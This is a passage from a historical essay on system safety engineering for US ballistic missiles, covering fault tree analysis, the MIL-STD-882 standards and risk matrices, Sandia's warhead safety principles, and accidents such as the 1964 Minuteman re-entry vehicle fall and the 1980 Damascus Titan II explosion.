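These rules would have excluded much of what had gone wrong in the earlier missiles. Missiles with gyroscopes or plugs fitted the wrong way round were not properly connected. The actions of the welder at Searcy and the managers who overruled the safety engineer would have counted as human intervention. At Vandenberg, the crew lowered a fuelled Titan I, although its designers had expected crews only to raise the missile when it was fuelled. A tree could have included the failure of the lift's drive only if the analyst had treated lowering a fuelled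 missile as part of normal operation.

There were practical reasons for the rules. Companies could look up or measure the failure rate of a transistor, but nobody had such a figure for an officer under strain. Deliberate misuse was a separate danger with its own remedies. Boeing's plan also called for separate analyses of test, checkout and maintenance equipment, to find out whether a failure there could leave a missile in an unsafe state after the technicians had gone. Still, the calculation gave only the chance of a launch caused by equipment. Anyone who took it for the chance of an unwanted launch from all causes would overestimate the missile's safety.

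Fault trees can include people, so leaving them out was a choice. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide to using the method on aircraft, told analysts to include both deliberate and inadvertent human error. Its example of a deliberate error is activating the wrong switch. A person's mistake is easy to add to a tree, but it is hard to find a credible probability for it. Boeing used flight simulators to measure how often crews could cope with an emergency, but described putting numbers on human performance as "a slow and sometimes painful process".

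### Weak points and doubtful totals

Bell's engineers warned that even a careful model might not represent the real situation adequately, and that people tend to trust definite numbers once they have them, "forgetting their shaky foundations". They described their own probabilities as "not sacred" and not necessarily accurate to the two figures given.

One of their calculations shows why the warning was needed. They calculated the probability that an endless random stream of ones and zeros in the launch equipment would produce a valid 56-bit launch code. For ten silos over ten years, it was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they expressed as one code in about 200,000 years. They called the random stream an artificial invention, meant only to help set a bound on how the system would perform. A real fault might replay part of a genuine message, for example, and could then produce the right code much sooner.

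The Fletcher committee's objection about overlooked faults also applies to fault trees, because the total at the top covers only the faults that someone has drawn. DeLong writes that Bell's results were so close to observed data that engineers used the method in the design of Minuteman II, but he does not say which data. It is very unlikely that they were data on unwanted launches, because the Strategic Air Command did not receive its first Minutemen until three months after Bell finished. Bell's results probably matched data on equipment failures lower down in the tree.

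The better defence of fault trees is that they locate weak points even when the totals are doubtful. Bell's engineers made this argument when they wrote that their figures were useful for "pinpointing critical areas". Two of the three purposes in Boeing's 1963 plan were to identify the failures that contributed too much to the risk and to recommend corrections. In its later guide, Boeing claimed that a tree is extremely useful for finding weak points "whether or not numerical analysis is applied". Ericson thinks fault trees can be valuable when information is incomplete, though he calls them only a model of reality. Schneeweiss writes in *Advanced Fault Tree Modeling* that numerical results are easy to get only for independent faults whose statistics stay constant over time, but that even a partial analysis has some value in other cases.

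The water heater example supports this defence, because all three ways of bursting the tank involve the relief valve even if every failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten. Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. Overestimating every rate by the same factor does not change the ranking of combinations with the same number of failures, although the ranking can change if some rates are much too high and others much too low.

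People cannot find the weak points in a large tree by looking, however. Boeing estimated that a tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of paths to the top, and one with 200 gates has millions. Analysts therefore used computers to simulate the system. In each trial, the computer made parts fail at random according to their failure rates, checked whether the top event followed, and recorded the path if it did. The paths that appeared most often were the weak points.

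Because the top events were rare, Boeing needed about ten million trials to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 with reasonable confidence. For a typical tree with 300 gates, each trial took a tenth of a second, so the full run took about 275 hours. Boeing's engineers shortened this with importance sampling, in which the computer makes failures artificially frequent and then reduces their weight in the final count to compensate. Each trial took ten times as long, but they usually needed only 1,000, which took 17 minutes.

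Boeing demonstrated the procedure on the nosewheel steering of an imaginary airliner during take-off. The first simulation gave about twelve losses of steering in 100 million flight hours. It also singled out six faults, including loose parts that could jam the pedal linkage and jams in the left and right metering valves. A jam in either valve blocked the whole steering system. The engineers then assumed corrections, including a cover for the linkage and a device to stop one jammed valve from blocking the system. In a second simulation, the losses fell to about four. The discovery about the valves was useful even if the two figures were inaccurate, and an engineer could have confirmed it by looking at the drawings.

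This use of fault trees still relies on numbers more than the water heater example did, because the computer selected the six faults by how often they occurred. If the estimated failure rate for the valves had been far too low, the problem might have gone unnoticed among the many other paths.

The weak point may even be a fault that is missing from the tree. Suppose the water tank can corrode until it bursts at normal pressure. This could happen even if the sensor, the controller and the relief valve all worked, so the formula becomes A(B + C + D) + K, where K is a corroded tank. If A to D each have a probability of one in a thousand, the original combinations add up to three in a million. A corroded tank with a probability of one in 100,000 would then be the main danger, but anyone using the old tree would still think the relief valve was the weak point.

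Analysts could also leave out a danger they had already identified. Bell's method allowed them to assign a fault a probability of zero if they could not estimate its probability but judged it exceedingly small. If such a fault fed an AND gate, they could ignore the entire branch below that gate. This kept the trees manageable, and they were probably right to omit most of these branches. But if the judgement was wrong, later calculation could not reveal the mistake, because it no longer included the branch. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written partly for training in nuclear power, advises putting the greatest effort into making the model an accurate picture of the real system. It warns that a decision based on a grossly wrong model will be wrong too.

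## What did the Air Force require of its contractors?

A company that made one part of a missile had little commercial reason to search its own equipment for ways it could start a launch, and usually did so because its contract required it. Boeing cites the letter contract that required its fault tree analysis at the start of its plan for that work. Between 1962 and 1969 the Air Force, and then the Department of Defense, put such requirements into general specifications that officials could attach to other contracts.

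### From Exhibit 62-41 to MIL-STD-882

The Ballistic Systems Division issued the first of these specifications, Exhibit 62-41, in 1962. An exhibit is an attachment to a contract, so this one bound only companies whose contracts included it. According to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, it covered ballistic missiles.

In 1963 the Air Force followed it with MIL-S-38130, a specification for its systems in general. G. P. Haviland called it "A Safety Milestone" in the title of a February 1964 magazine article, which Gordon cites. A revision, MIL-S-38130A, came out on 6 June 1966. McAllister and Turner say it covered aircraft, space systems and electronics.

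Three years later, the Department of Defense replaced the Air Force specification with an 18-page standard for all the armed services, *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), better known as MIL-STD-882. It is dated 15 July, which matches the month given by the Air Force Safety Agency but not the one given by Leveson. According to the safety specialist Robert Smith, it made a system safety programme mandatory for everything the Department bought. The rule later became more flexible. A Department of Defense instruction required the 1977 edition for every major purchase but let officials tailor it, and for smaller purchases its use depended on how severe the hazards were.

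| Document | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit 62-41 | 1962 | First system safety specification for missiles |
| MIL-S-38130 | 1963 | Extended the requirement beyond missiles |
| MIL-S-38130A | June 1966, reissued March 1967 | Added modernisation and retrofit |
| MIL-STD-882 | July 1969 | Covered all services; defined levels of severity |
| MIL-STD-882A | June 1977 | Added levels of probability and formal acceptance of risk |
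| MIL-STD-882B | March 1984, revised July 1987 | Added a risk matrix and divided the work into separate tasks |
| MIL-STD-882C | January 1993, revised January 1996 | Combined hardware and software tasks |
| MIL-STD-882D | February 2000 | Described the results required and dropped the tasks |
| MIL-STD-882E | May 2012, changed September 2023 | Restored the tasks |

### Seven companies, one analysis

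Under Boeing's 1963 plan for the later Minuteman, for example, seven companies had to take part. Thiokol, Aerojet General and Hercules made the rocket motors, Autonetics the guidance system and AVCO the re-entry vehicle. Sylvania supplied ground electronics, and Boeing assembled and tested the whole system.

Each company drew fault trees for its own equipment and sent them to Boeing with supporting data, such as failure probabilities and worst-case calculations. As integrating contractor, Boeing combined the trees into one for the whole weapon, resolved problems at the interfaces and submitted the result to the Air Force every quarter. The combined analysis covered both inadvertent launches and faulty ones, where a missile takes off with a malfunction or the wrong flight instructions.

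The companies met on the third Tuesday of each month, or on the day before the quarterly meeting with the Air Force. Each had to send someone who understood the work and could commit to a delivery date at the meeting. Boeing kept a log of the data the companies still had to give one another. Whoever had to supply the data wrote the entry and put a date on it, so the companies were less likely to overlook a question about an interface.

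All the contractors used the same definitions, symbols and rules for how long a fault lasts. One contractor supplied the figures for noise and crosstalk on the cables, and the others used those instead of making their own estimates. Using common terms also prevented errors in the calculations, because if a power supply appeared under two names, its failure would be counted as two independent faults.

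Boeing had to leave any material that a company marked as proprietary out of the published reports. Its analysts could still look for a fault that two companies shared, but readers could not always check the analysts' work.

Under the plan, any contractor could propose a design change, but it had to consult the others and send the proposal to the Ballistic Systems Division, which made the decision. Boeing could not order another company to change a design.

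### The procedure, applied to a silo lift

MIL-STD-882 set out a procedure for systems of any kind. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Military Specifications, Standards and Contract Clauses Specifying Controls* (1978), a guide to protecting electronics from static electricity, reprints much of the standard's wording. The 1960 accident in which a lift dropped a fuelled Titan I can illustrate the procedure. The hazard record described here is imaginary and written with hindsight.

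A contractor began by writing a system safety programme plan, which had to explain how the company would meet its safety requirements, how designers would learn of known deficiencies, and what safety data the contractors would exchange. For the lift, the plan would name an engineer responsible for the hazard and require the missile's builder to tell the lift's builder the fuelled missile's weight and any change to it.

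The preliminary hazard analysis came next. It was a broad study without calculations, which engineers used to write safety requirements into the design specifications. Later editions added a preliminary hazard list before it, which mostly just named the hazards. The list's entry for the lift might be "fuelled missile falls inside the silo". The analysis would then add possible causes and a first requirement, that the lift must hold a full load at any height and move it safely up and down.

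More detailed analyses followed as the design took shape. A subsystem analysis would cover the lift's drive, brake and counterweights, and a system analysis would cover how the lift connected with everything else. An analyst doing the system analysis might notice that crews had to lower a loaded missile before they could drain it, and ask whether the drain lines could go at the top.

The operating hazard analysis covered what people would do during testing, maintenance and training as well as normal operation. An analyst would therefore have to go through a launch rehearsal step by step, including the order to stop, and would probably have found the Titan I fault by doing so.

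The engineers then ranked the hazard by severity. A fall that could destroy the silo and kill its crew was catastrophic, the worst of four categories, which in 1969 was Category IV. McAllister and Turner note that the 1977 edition reversed the numbering, making Category I the worst, so anyone reading an old hazard record needs to know which edition its author used.

After choosing a remedy, the contractor had to verify it. A crew could test the lift, for example, by raising and lowering ballast as heavy as the fuelled missile before any propellant reached the site. Boeing's *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards, Minimum* (1962) already required load tests of hoists at the first Minuteman bases, initially and at intervals afterwards. The 1969 standard required contractors to look for new hazards whenever they changed a design, so even after a successful test, engineers would have to reassess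 the lift if the missile became heavier.

Some risk would remain, because the drive and the brake could both fail. The 2000 edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety*, requires that the remaining risk be reported to the appropriate authority, who must accept the risk. The lift's record would therefore end with the name of the person who accepted the risk, and the date.

### Which remedy came first

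The 1969 standard listed four kinds of remedy in order of preference. Contractors were to consider a later one only if the earlier ones could not deal with the hazard adequately. For the lift, the choices might be:

1. **Design:** let crews drain the missile at the surface, so that they never have to lower it full.
2. **Safety devices:** fit a brake that grips automatically if the lift descends too fast.
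3. **Warning devices:** sound an alarm if the load on the drive exceeds its limit.
4. **Procedures and training:** clear the silo before lowering a fuelled missile, and train the crew to do it slowly.

The remedies that depend least on things going right later come first. If crews never lower a full missile, they don't have to remember how to do it safely. A brake needs no one's attention during the fall, but technicians must maintain it, and the 1977 edition added a requirement for periodic checks of such devices. An alarm helps only if someone hears it and has time to act, and the Titan I fell too suddenly for a warning at that moment to help. Procedures work only if people follow them every time, and crews under pressure had already skipped steps in the early launches.

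Designing for safety also costs less if engineers start early. Moving a drain line on a drawing, for example, costs far less than moving it in a finished silo. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety come during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design.

The order is a good guide, but it does not guarantee the safest result. Titan II eliminated both the lift and liquid oxygen, but its storable propellants introduced new hazards, so a list of only the hazards it removed would have made it look much safer than it was.

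The boundaries between the remedies are also debatable. The 1969 standard classed redundancy as good design, although a redundant part such as a second brake seems to belong with the safety devices. Drafts of the current edition added a separate step for engineered safety features. One of McAllister and Turner's examples of such a feature is a brake that stops a lift when its cable loses tension.

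### What safety staff could and could not do

Under the 1969 standard, safety engineers took part in design reviews and examined drawings and specifications. If a contractor could not eliminate a catastrophic or critical hazard, or control it to a specified probability, it had to present the alternatives immediately to the government office buying the system, which then made the decision. This stopped contractors from quietly accepting such hazards to protect their schedules, although the buying office also had a schedule to meet.

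Within the company, management was responsible for safety. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (MIL-STD-882C, 1993) makes the contractor's programme manager responsible for setting up and directing the safety programme. A good argument for this is that fixing a hazard takes money and engineers, which the programme manager controls. Designers might also feel free to ignore safety if a separate department were responsible for it. But the manager is usually also responsible for cost and delivery, and may find reasons to think a risk acceptable.

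Programmes also had few safety staff. The Air Force Safety Agency says that most programmes need one or two safety people in the government office and four or five at the contractor when the work is at its peak. A very large programme, such as the B-1B bomber, might have 30 or 40 in all. In *USAF System Safety Programs* (1979), the Air Force told each major command to run an effective programme "within existing command resources", so a command could not count on extra money for it. A handful of people could not analyse a whole weapon themselves, so they had to rely on designers to do much of the work and report what they found.

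Boeing's 1962 standards for the Minuteman bases put the area supervisor in charge of both the work and the safety precautions. Before a crew put a missile into a silo or took it out, the supervisor had to clear the site of anyone who was not needed and see that a fifteen-item safety checklist was complete. Among other things, the safety control switch had to be locked at "safe", the space for the mechanical decoder had to be empty, and the steady wind had to be below 39 knots. A "safety surveillant" inspected each site daily but had to report urgent problems to the supervisor or a safety officer. The "Program Plan" section of this edition was marked only "To be added".

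Some of the Boeing rules left the supervisor no choice. Nobody could enter an underground space if its oxygen was below a critical level, 17 per cent at sea level. The earlier silo test that ended in an oxygen fire apparently had no upper limit on oxygen. A fixed limit probably protects people better than giving the safety engineer a higher rank, provided that someone has foreseen the danger and chosen the right number.

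### The first edition and the present one

The Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-882E* on 11 May 2012, and it is still in force. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a change issued in September 2023 added material on reducing harm to civilians, and a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government standard. Any revision would be called MIL-STD-882F. In May 2026, the US Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still referred to 882E's risk levels.

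The general approach is still similar to that of 1969, but the test for an acceptable hazard has changed. The first edition required contractors to eliminate the worst hazards or control them to "a specified probability of occurrence". In 1977 this became "an acceptable level", which gave more weight to the judgement of whoever accepted the risk. The present edition combines severity and probability into a level of risk, and the people who buy and manage the system decide whether to accept that risk.

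The requirement to carry out particular analyses has weakened in one respect. The 1969 standard required an operating hazard analysis, but in 882E the detailed analyses are optional tasks that the buyer selects. According to NDIA, the defence industry's association, a contract that cites 882E without naming any tasks makes mandatory only Sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and the general process. A contractor would still have to look for hazards, but a separate study of how crews use a lift could depend on whether the official who wrote the contract asked for one.

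### The risk matrix

The 1969 edition had no risk matrix, a grid that combines severity with probability. The 1984 edition included one in an appendix. The 2000 edition numbered the cells from 1, for the most serious risks, to 20, for the least. McAllister and Turner explain that that edition's probabilities apply to a single item, such as one silo, not to the whole fleet.

| Probability for one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
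|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than 1 in 10 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

"Probable" and "occasional" each cover a tenfold range, but "remote" covers a thousandfold range. McAllister and Turner attribute this to a committee that had too few levels to descend by factors of ten, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed almost unreachable.

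Very different risks can therefore share a cell. Suppose a fuelled missile has a 9-in-10,000 chance of falling during a silo's life, and the fall would kill ten people. Suppose also that a loose grating in the same silo has a 2-in-a-million chance of killing one worker. Both hazards are remote and catastrophic, so both score 8. But the missile accident is 450 times as likely and would kill ten times as many people, so its expected death toll is 4,500 times as high.

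The matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. If the grating's probability were 11 in 10,000, it would move up to "occasional" and score 4, which would rank it above the missile at 8. Yet its expected death toll would still be only about an eighth of the missile's.

The rating also depends on what the analyst counts. If the chance of a missile falling is 9 in 10,000 at each silo, the chance of at least one fall among 150 silos is about 13 per cent, so the same hazard is "remote" for one silo and "frequent" for the group. McAllister and Turner point out that the 1993 edition did not specify whether to rate the single silo or the group. An analyst could also lower a rating by splitting one hazard into two. A 15-in-10,000 chance of a missile falling is "occasional". If the analyst instead records a drive failure at 8 in 10,000 and a cable failure at 7 in 10,000, each is "remote", although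 the lift is no safer.

There are still good reasons to keep the matrix. Leveson, who prefers qualitative methods to quantitative ones, argues that subjective judgements of likelihood are usually adequate early in a design, when engineers have nothing else. If they waited for precise figures, it would be too late for the cheap remedies. A calculated probability might not be better anyway, since it can leave out the most important fault.

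The matrix also gives companies and officials a quick way to decide who must look at a risk. Since 1993 the standard has linked levels of risk to levels of acceptance, so the decision on a risk in a worse cell can go to a more senior person. Rough categories are adequate for that, but much less suitable for deciding which of two hazards in the same cell to fix first. Engineers can avoid most of this problem by writing the estimated probability, the number of people at risk and the number of silos next to the score. With those figures, they would see at once whether the missile or the grating needed attention.

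## Did system safety make the missiles safer?

System safety probably made an unwanted Minuteman launch less likely, because a safety review led the Air Force to add the Launch Enable System. It is much harder to tell whether system safety also reduced explosions and other accidents, because the Air Force introduced its safety requirements in the same years that it switched from liquid to solid fuel. Solid fuel would have ended the explosions during propellant loading even without any safety analysis.

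The best evidence would be a comparison of accidents per missile-year (one missile standing in its silo for one year) between two similar missiles, only one of them designed under a safety programme, but the Air Force never built such a pair. Weaker evidence comes from hazards that engineers removed before a missile went on alert, and from design changes recorded as results of a safety analysis. Near misses can show whether safeguards worked when something went wrong.

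### The accident record

| Missile | Serious accidents at launch sites | Rate of explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas F | Four explosions, 1963–1964 | One per 18 missile-years in the worst year |
| Titan I | Explosions at Vandenberg (1960) and near Chico (1962) | None calculated, because neither missile was on alert |
| Titan II, Arkansas only | Fire (1965), oxidiser leak (1978), explosion (1980) | About one per 430 site-years |
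| Minuteman | Fall of a re-entry vehicle (1964), missile damaged during repairs (2014) | Apparently none in at least 20,000 missile-years |

The Atlas F rate comes from four losses in just under a year among 72 silos (six squadrons of twelve), so the rate over the missile's whole service was lower. Arkansas had 18 Titan II sites, according to The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020). If all had stood ready from 1963 to 1987, they would have accumulated 432 site-years. The calculation leaves out Titan II missiles in other states, so it may overstate the risk. The Minuteman fleet peaked at 1,000 missiles and still had 400 in 2017, according to the Associated Press's *Details of South Dakota nuclear-missile accident released* (2017). Even 400 missiles kept for fifty years would amount to 20,000 missile-years, and there is no public record of a Minuteman exploding in its silo while on alert.

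The differences are enormous, but their order is what one would expect from the propellants alone. The missile historian David Stumpf writes in a special journal issue from the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025) that solid-fuel missiles needed much less maintenance than Atlas and Titan I. Less maintenance meant that people and tools spent fewer hours near a missile.

Retiring Atlas and Titan I in 1965 would also have lowered the whole force's accident rate, even if nobody had written a safety specification. Experience probably helped, but it did not make Titan II steadily safer, since the missile's worst explosion came seventeen years after it went on alert.

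Solid fuel cannot explain why no Minuteman has ever launched by accident, because a solid motor is always ready to burn. Safe design deserves some of the credit, but the clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty thousand missile-years equals forty squadrons of fifty missiles, each on alert for ten years. If every squadron had a one-in-100 chance of an accidental launch per decade, the chance of no launch at all would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. If each squadron's chance were one in 2,400, the chance of no launch would be 98 per cent. The record therefore does not show whether the design was excellent or mediocre. It is evidence only against a poor design, since a one-in-14 chance per squadron would give a clean record only about 5 per cent of the time.

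Design changes are better evidence. The Launch Enable System came from the Fletcher committee's safety review, although safety was not the only reason for it. A manuscript of July 1961, listed in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division file, has 25 pages on making Minuteman more flexible and six on nuclear safety. Specific changes that came from a fault tree are harder to find. Boeing's 1963 plan shows that engineers were supposed to recommend corrections, but not which ones the Air Force adopted.

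Near misses are difficult to count because the Air Force has not always disclosed them, so a low count may mean that few occurred or that few were disclosed. In May 2014 a crew troubleshooting a Minuteman III in its silo caused damage that Air Force Global Strike Command estimated at about $1.8 million. The Air Force kept the accident from a Pentagon team that was reviewing the nuclear force, and classified the investigation report, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Air Force withheld nuclear mishap from Pentagon review team*.

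### A re-entry vehicle falls, December 1964

On 5 December 1964, two airmen went to silo Lima-02, near Vale in South Dakota, to repair its intruder alarm. The Minuteman missile inside was on alert with a thermonuclear warhead. University of Arkansas Press' *Minuteman IB Broken Arrow* (2016), which draws on the Air Force accident report, describes how they tested a relay by pulling out a fuse, pushing it back and listening for a click. They had no fuse puller, so one of them used a screwdriver. He heard no click and tried twice more. On the third try, there was an explosion in the launch tube as the fuse made contact.

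One of the missile's retrorockets had fired. These small rockets sat below the re-entry vehicle, the cone that held the warhead, and were meant to push the last stage away from it in space. The pressure blew the 750-pound cone off the missile. It fell about 75 feet to the silo floor, gouging the second stage's casing on the way. The gouges did not reach the propellant, and nobody was hurt.

The Associated Press reports that the retrorocket had faulty wiring. Bob Hicks, an airman who helped recover the warhead, believes that the screwdriver touched both the live side of the fuse and its grounded holder, and that current reached the rocket through a badly insulated wire. According to the accident report, the explosion happened when the fuse went back in. In both accounts, work on an alarm set off an unrelated rocket.

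The Fletcher committee and Bell Telephone Laboratories had both worried that stray electricity could ignite a Minuteman. But the top event in Bell's fault tree was ignition of the first stage, and Boeing's 1963 plan covered unwanted and faulty launches, so neither covered a retrorocket firing while the missile stayed in its silo. Boeing's analysts also assumed properly connected equipment and left out human intervention, whereas this accident apparently required both a faulty wire and a man using a screwdriver. A tree headed "any rocket or explosive device fires in the silo" would have given analysts a reason to examine the retrorocket circuits.

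The Air Force's investigators finished in a week. They named "personnel error" as the primary cause and noted that the technician had not used the authorised tool, a fuse puller. Censors have blacked out much of the findings and recommendations, so it is unclear whether the investigators also wanted changes to the wiring. A rule requiring fuse pullers works only if every technician remembers to bring one, whereas better isolation of the retrorockets would have guarded against stray current from any source. The three main stages already had sockets for safety pins that cut off their igniters, and crews inserted these pins after the accident.

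The recovery brought new hazards. The bomb disposal team on site had not trained on this missile. Petersen (1965), in *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle*, writes that the team's leader was certain the warhead's high explosive had broken up, though X-rays later showed no cracks. Petersen worked for the Sandia Corporation, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. He wanted to insulate the warhead from the crane, in case stray currents were flowing in the ground. The rocket engineers objected that in the cold, dry air a nylon cargo net might build up static electricity and discharge it. They settled on a high-resistance grounding cable, which lets static drain away but carries only a small current.

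The Air Force had not asked the weapons laboratories for help and was ready to proceed alone. Petersen recommended that in future the laboratories respond at the first sign of trouble, whether or not anyone asked them. He made no recommendation on how to prevent another such accident.

### Damascus, September 1980

On 18 September 1980, two airmen were checking the pressure in the oxidiser tank of a Titan II near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile had survived the 1965 fire near Searcy. At about 6:30 p.m. one of the airmen dropped a wrench socket. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, the socket fell about eighty feet and pierced the first-stage fuel tank, which began to leak.

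The crew had left the site by nine o'clock, and police then began evacuating nearby homes. At about three in the morning, the missile exploded as two technicians who had gone in to investigate the leak were trying to leave. Senior Airman David Livingston died and 21 people were injured, according to the Arkansas Leader (2006). The 750-ton silo door landed a quarter of a mile away. The warhead did not detonate.

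As in South Dakota, a technician had used the wrong tool. Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015) reports that the workers had forgotten the proper wrench and picked up an unauthorised one that was serving as a doorstop. According to Surf Wiki, the Air Force had only recently begun requiring a torque wrench for the job, and the technician said he was already underground in his protective suit when he noticed his mistake. Going back would have delayed the job, so he carried on.

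The Air Force knew that a leaking Titan II was dangerous. In January 1978 an oxidiser leak at the same site had sent a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long across a highway, and four people had suffered ill effects. The web page *titan ii nuclear missile shut down* cites an assessment of the missile's condition and safety, prepared for the armed services committees of Congress in May 1980, four months before the explosion.

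It is less clear whether anyone had identified the hazard of a heavy tool falling onto a tank. An operating hazard analysis should have found it, because the airmen were handling a socket of several pounds above a missile full of fuel. A tether on the socket or a cover over the gap beside the missile would have been cheap and needed no new technology. The rule about the torque wrench was a poor substitute, because even if the approved wrench held its socket more securely, people can drop other things. The main design of Titan II predated the Air Force's first system safety specification, so the accident is better evidence of the problems of inheriting an old design than of how well the new methods worked.

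### How Sandia made warheads safe

The engineers who designed the warheads in both accidents relied less on calculating the odds of an accident than on physical features that would keep the weapon inert during one. Sandia Corporation wrote *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) with the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories to find a satisfactory balance between peacetime safety and readiness for use. As the National Security Archive (2022) summarises it, the engineers never assumed that the chance of an equipment malfunction was negligible. They wanted to isolate a weapon's detonators from sources of energy.

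A bomber crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, that January had shown why several safeguards might not be enough. As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out the safety pins of one hydrogen bomb. The bomb's parachute opened and its battery came on, just as they would have after a deliberate release. Only a switch still set to "safe" prevented a detonation. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate devices would have badly underestimated the danger, because a single crash defeated nearly all of them.

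By 1967 Sandia had ten design guidelines, which Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, lists in his history of the laboratory's safety work. They include the following:

- **Isolation:** keep the circuits that monitor a weapon separate from those that arm and fire it, and limit test currents to 100 milliamperes.
- **Unique signals:** arm the weapon only in response to something that happens in real use, such as the sustained acceleration of a launch.
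- **Fail-safe parts:** choose components that leave the weapon safe if they break or operate by accident.
- **Order:** make the arming steps work only in the right sequence.

The South Dakota accident shows the kind of failure that isolating circuits can prevent. Current from an alarm circuit apparently reached a retrorocket, so the missile lacked the kind of separation that Sandia wanted between a warhead's monitoring and firing circuits. The warhead stayed inert because its arming equipment was in the safe condition before the fall and the impact tore away its power supplies. Nothing suggests that designers had planned for the power supplies to tear away, so the outcome was due partly to luck as well as to good design.

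Stevens doubted that multiplying probabilities could establish safety. One of his examples was the high explosive around a warhead's nuclear core, which a fire or a fragment might set off at a single point. Some people accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear explosion if the detonation started at the most dangerous point, because the chance of it starting there was perhaps only one in a thousand. Multiplied together, these gave one in a million, which was generally understood to be the requirement. But if each estimate is ten times too low, the product is a hundred times too low. In 1968 a new definition applied the limit to a detonation starting at any one point, so designers could no longer rely on it starting at a less dangerous one.

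In the mid-1960s, Sandia engineers wrote a computer program that used the kind of logic found in fault trees to produce probability equations for complicated equipment. They tested it on an imaginary electric kitchen stove, which was too complicated for the program. Stevens thought that once the engineers had simplified the problem enough for the program to handle, the method was little better than the judgement of experienced reliability engineers. Boeing handled larger systems by simulating random failures instead of deriving exact equations, so the trial showed the limits of one program more than those of fault trees in general.

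The two approaches also depend on each other. The Launch Enable System was a form of isolation, because it interrupted the ignition circuit, and a fault tree can show where a design lacks such a barrier. Physical principles protect against some accidents that nobody has listed, but designers still have to decide which fires, impacts and currents a barrier must withstand. Petersen was worried about the damaged warhead even though its designers had meant it to stay safe "in all conceivable situations".

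### Can an organisation keep such a system safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He meant systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways, and in which trouble spreads too fast for anyone to understand and stop it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

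Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They found that these organisations put safety first, train constantly and have people check one another's work. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

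Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and came down mainly on Perrow's side. He reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, officers in Montana apparently rigged some of the first Minutemen so that they could launch the missiles on their own, bypassing a safeguard that the designers considered essential. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* takes another case from his book. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They were running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating, and the office that normally warned of satellites had been given other work because of the crisis.

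The South Dakota accident fits Perrow's theory well, since few people would expect a fuse in an alarm to fire a rocket. The Damascus accident does not fit it, because a heavy object falling and making a hole in a fuel tank is easy to understand and would have been fairly easy to prevent. Perrow's theory gives no reason to think that such failures of ordinary precautions are inevitable.

Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from accidents because their members want to avoid blame. Much evidence supports this. The South Dakota investigators blamed a technician within a week. In the late 1960s a Sandia engineer, Tom Brumleve, pointed out in a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more of the laboratory's staff worked on reliability than on safety. According to Stevens, Sandia recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president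 warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired, and officials mostly delayed.

The recovery in South Dakota offers some support to the Berkeley researchers, because the commander eventually listened to somebody who understood the equipment better than he did. Accounts differ on who that was. Hicks, who was twenty, recalls suggesting that a crane could lift the warhead out in a cargo net. The commander replied, "Airman, if I want an opinion from you, I'll ask," and asked him a couple of hours later. Petersen instead credits the plan to a scientist from the Livermore laboratory. The Air Force rehearsed the lift in another silo before attempting it.

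La Porte objected in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, because it had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. The reply is fair, but it makes the group's theory harder to test. Researchers can call an organisation highly reliable until it has an accident, and then say it lacked the necessary qualities. Perrow's theory has a similar problem, because a system that has had no accidents may still have one later.

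Sagan can treat each close call as a lucky escape and his critics can treat it as a safeguard that worked, so counting close calls does not settle the matter either. The number of safeguards left in each incident is more informative. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in most incidents only one or two things went wrong, out of several that would have had to go wrong for disaster to follow. At Goldsboro, by its count, five of the bomb's six safety devices failed.

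## How did the methods spread, and why were they revised?

NASA adopted the Air Force's approach to system safety after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Fault trees also spread to commercial aircraft, through Boeing, and later to nuclear power. Software then created a new problem for all these industries, because a program can do what its specification requires and still cause an accident. Leveson developed a different method, STPA, largely to address this problem.

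### NASA after the Apollo fire

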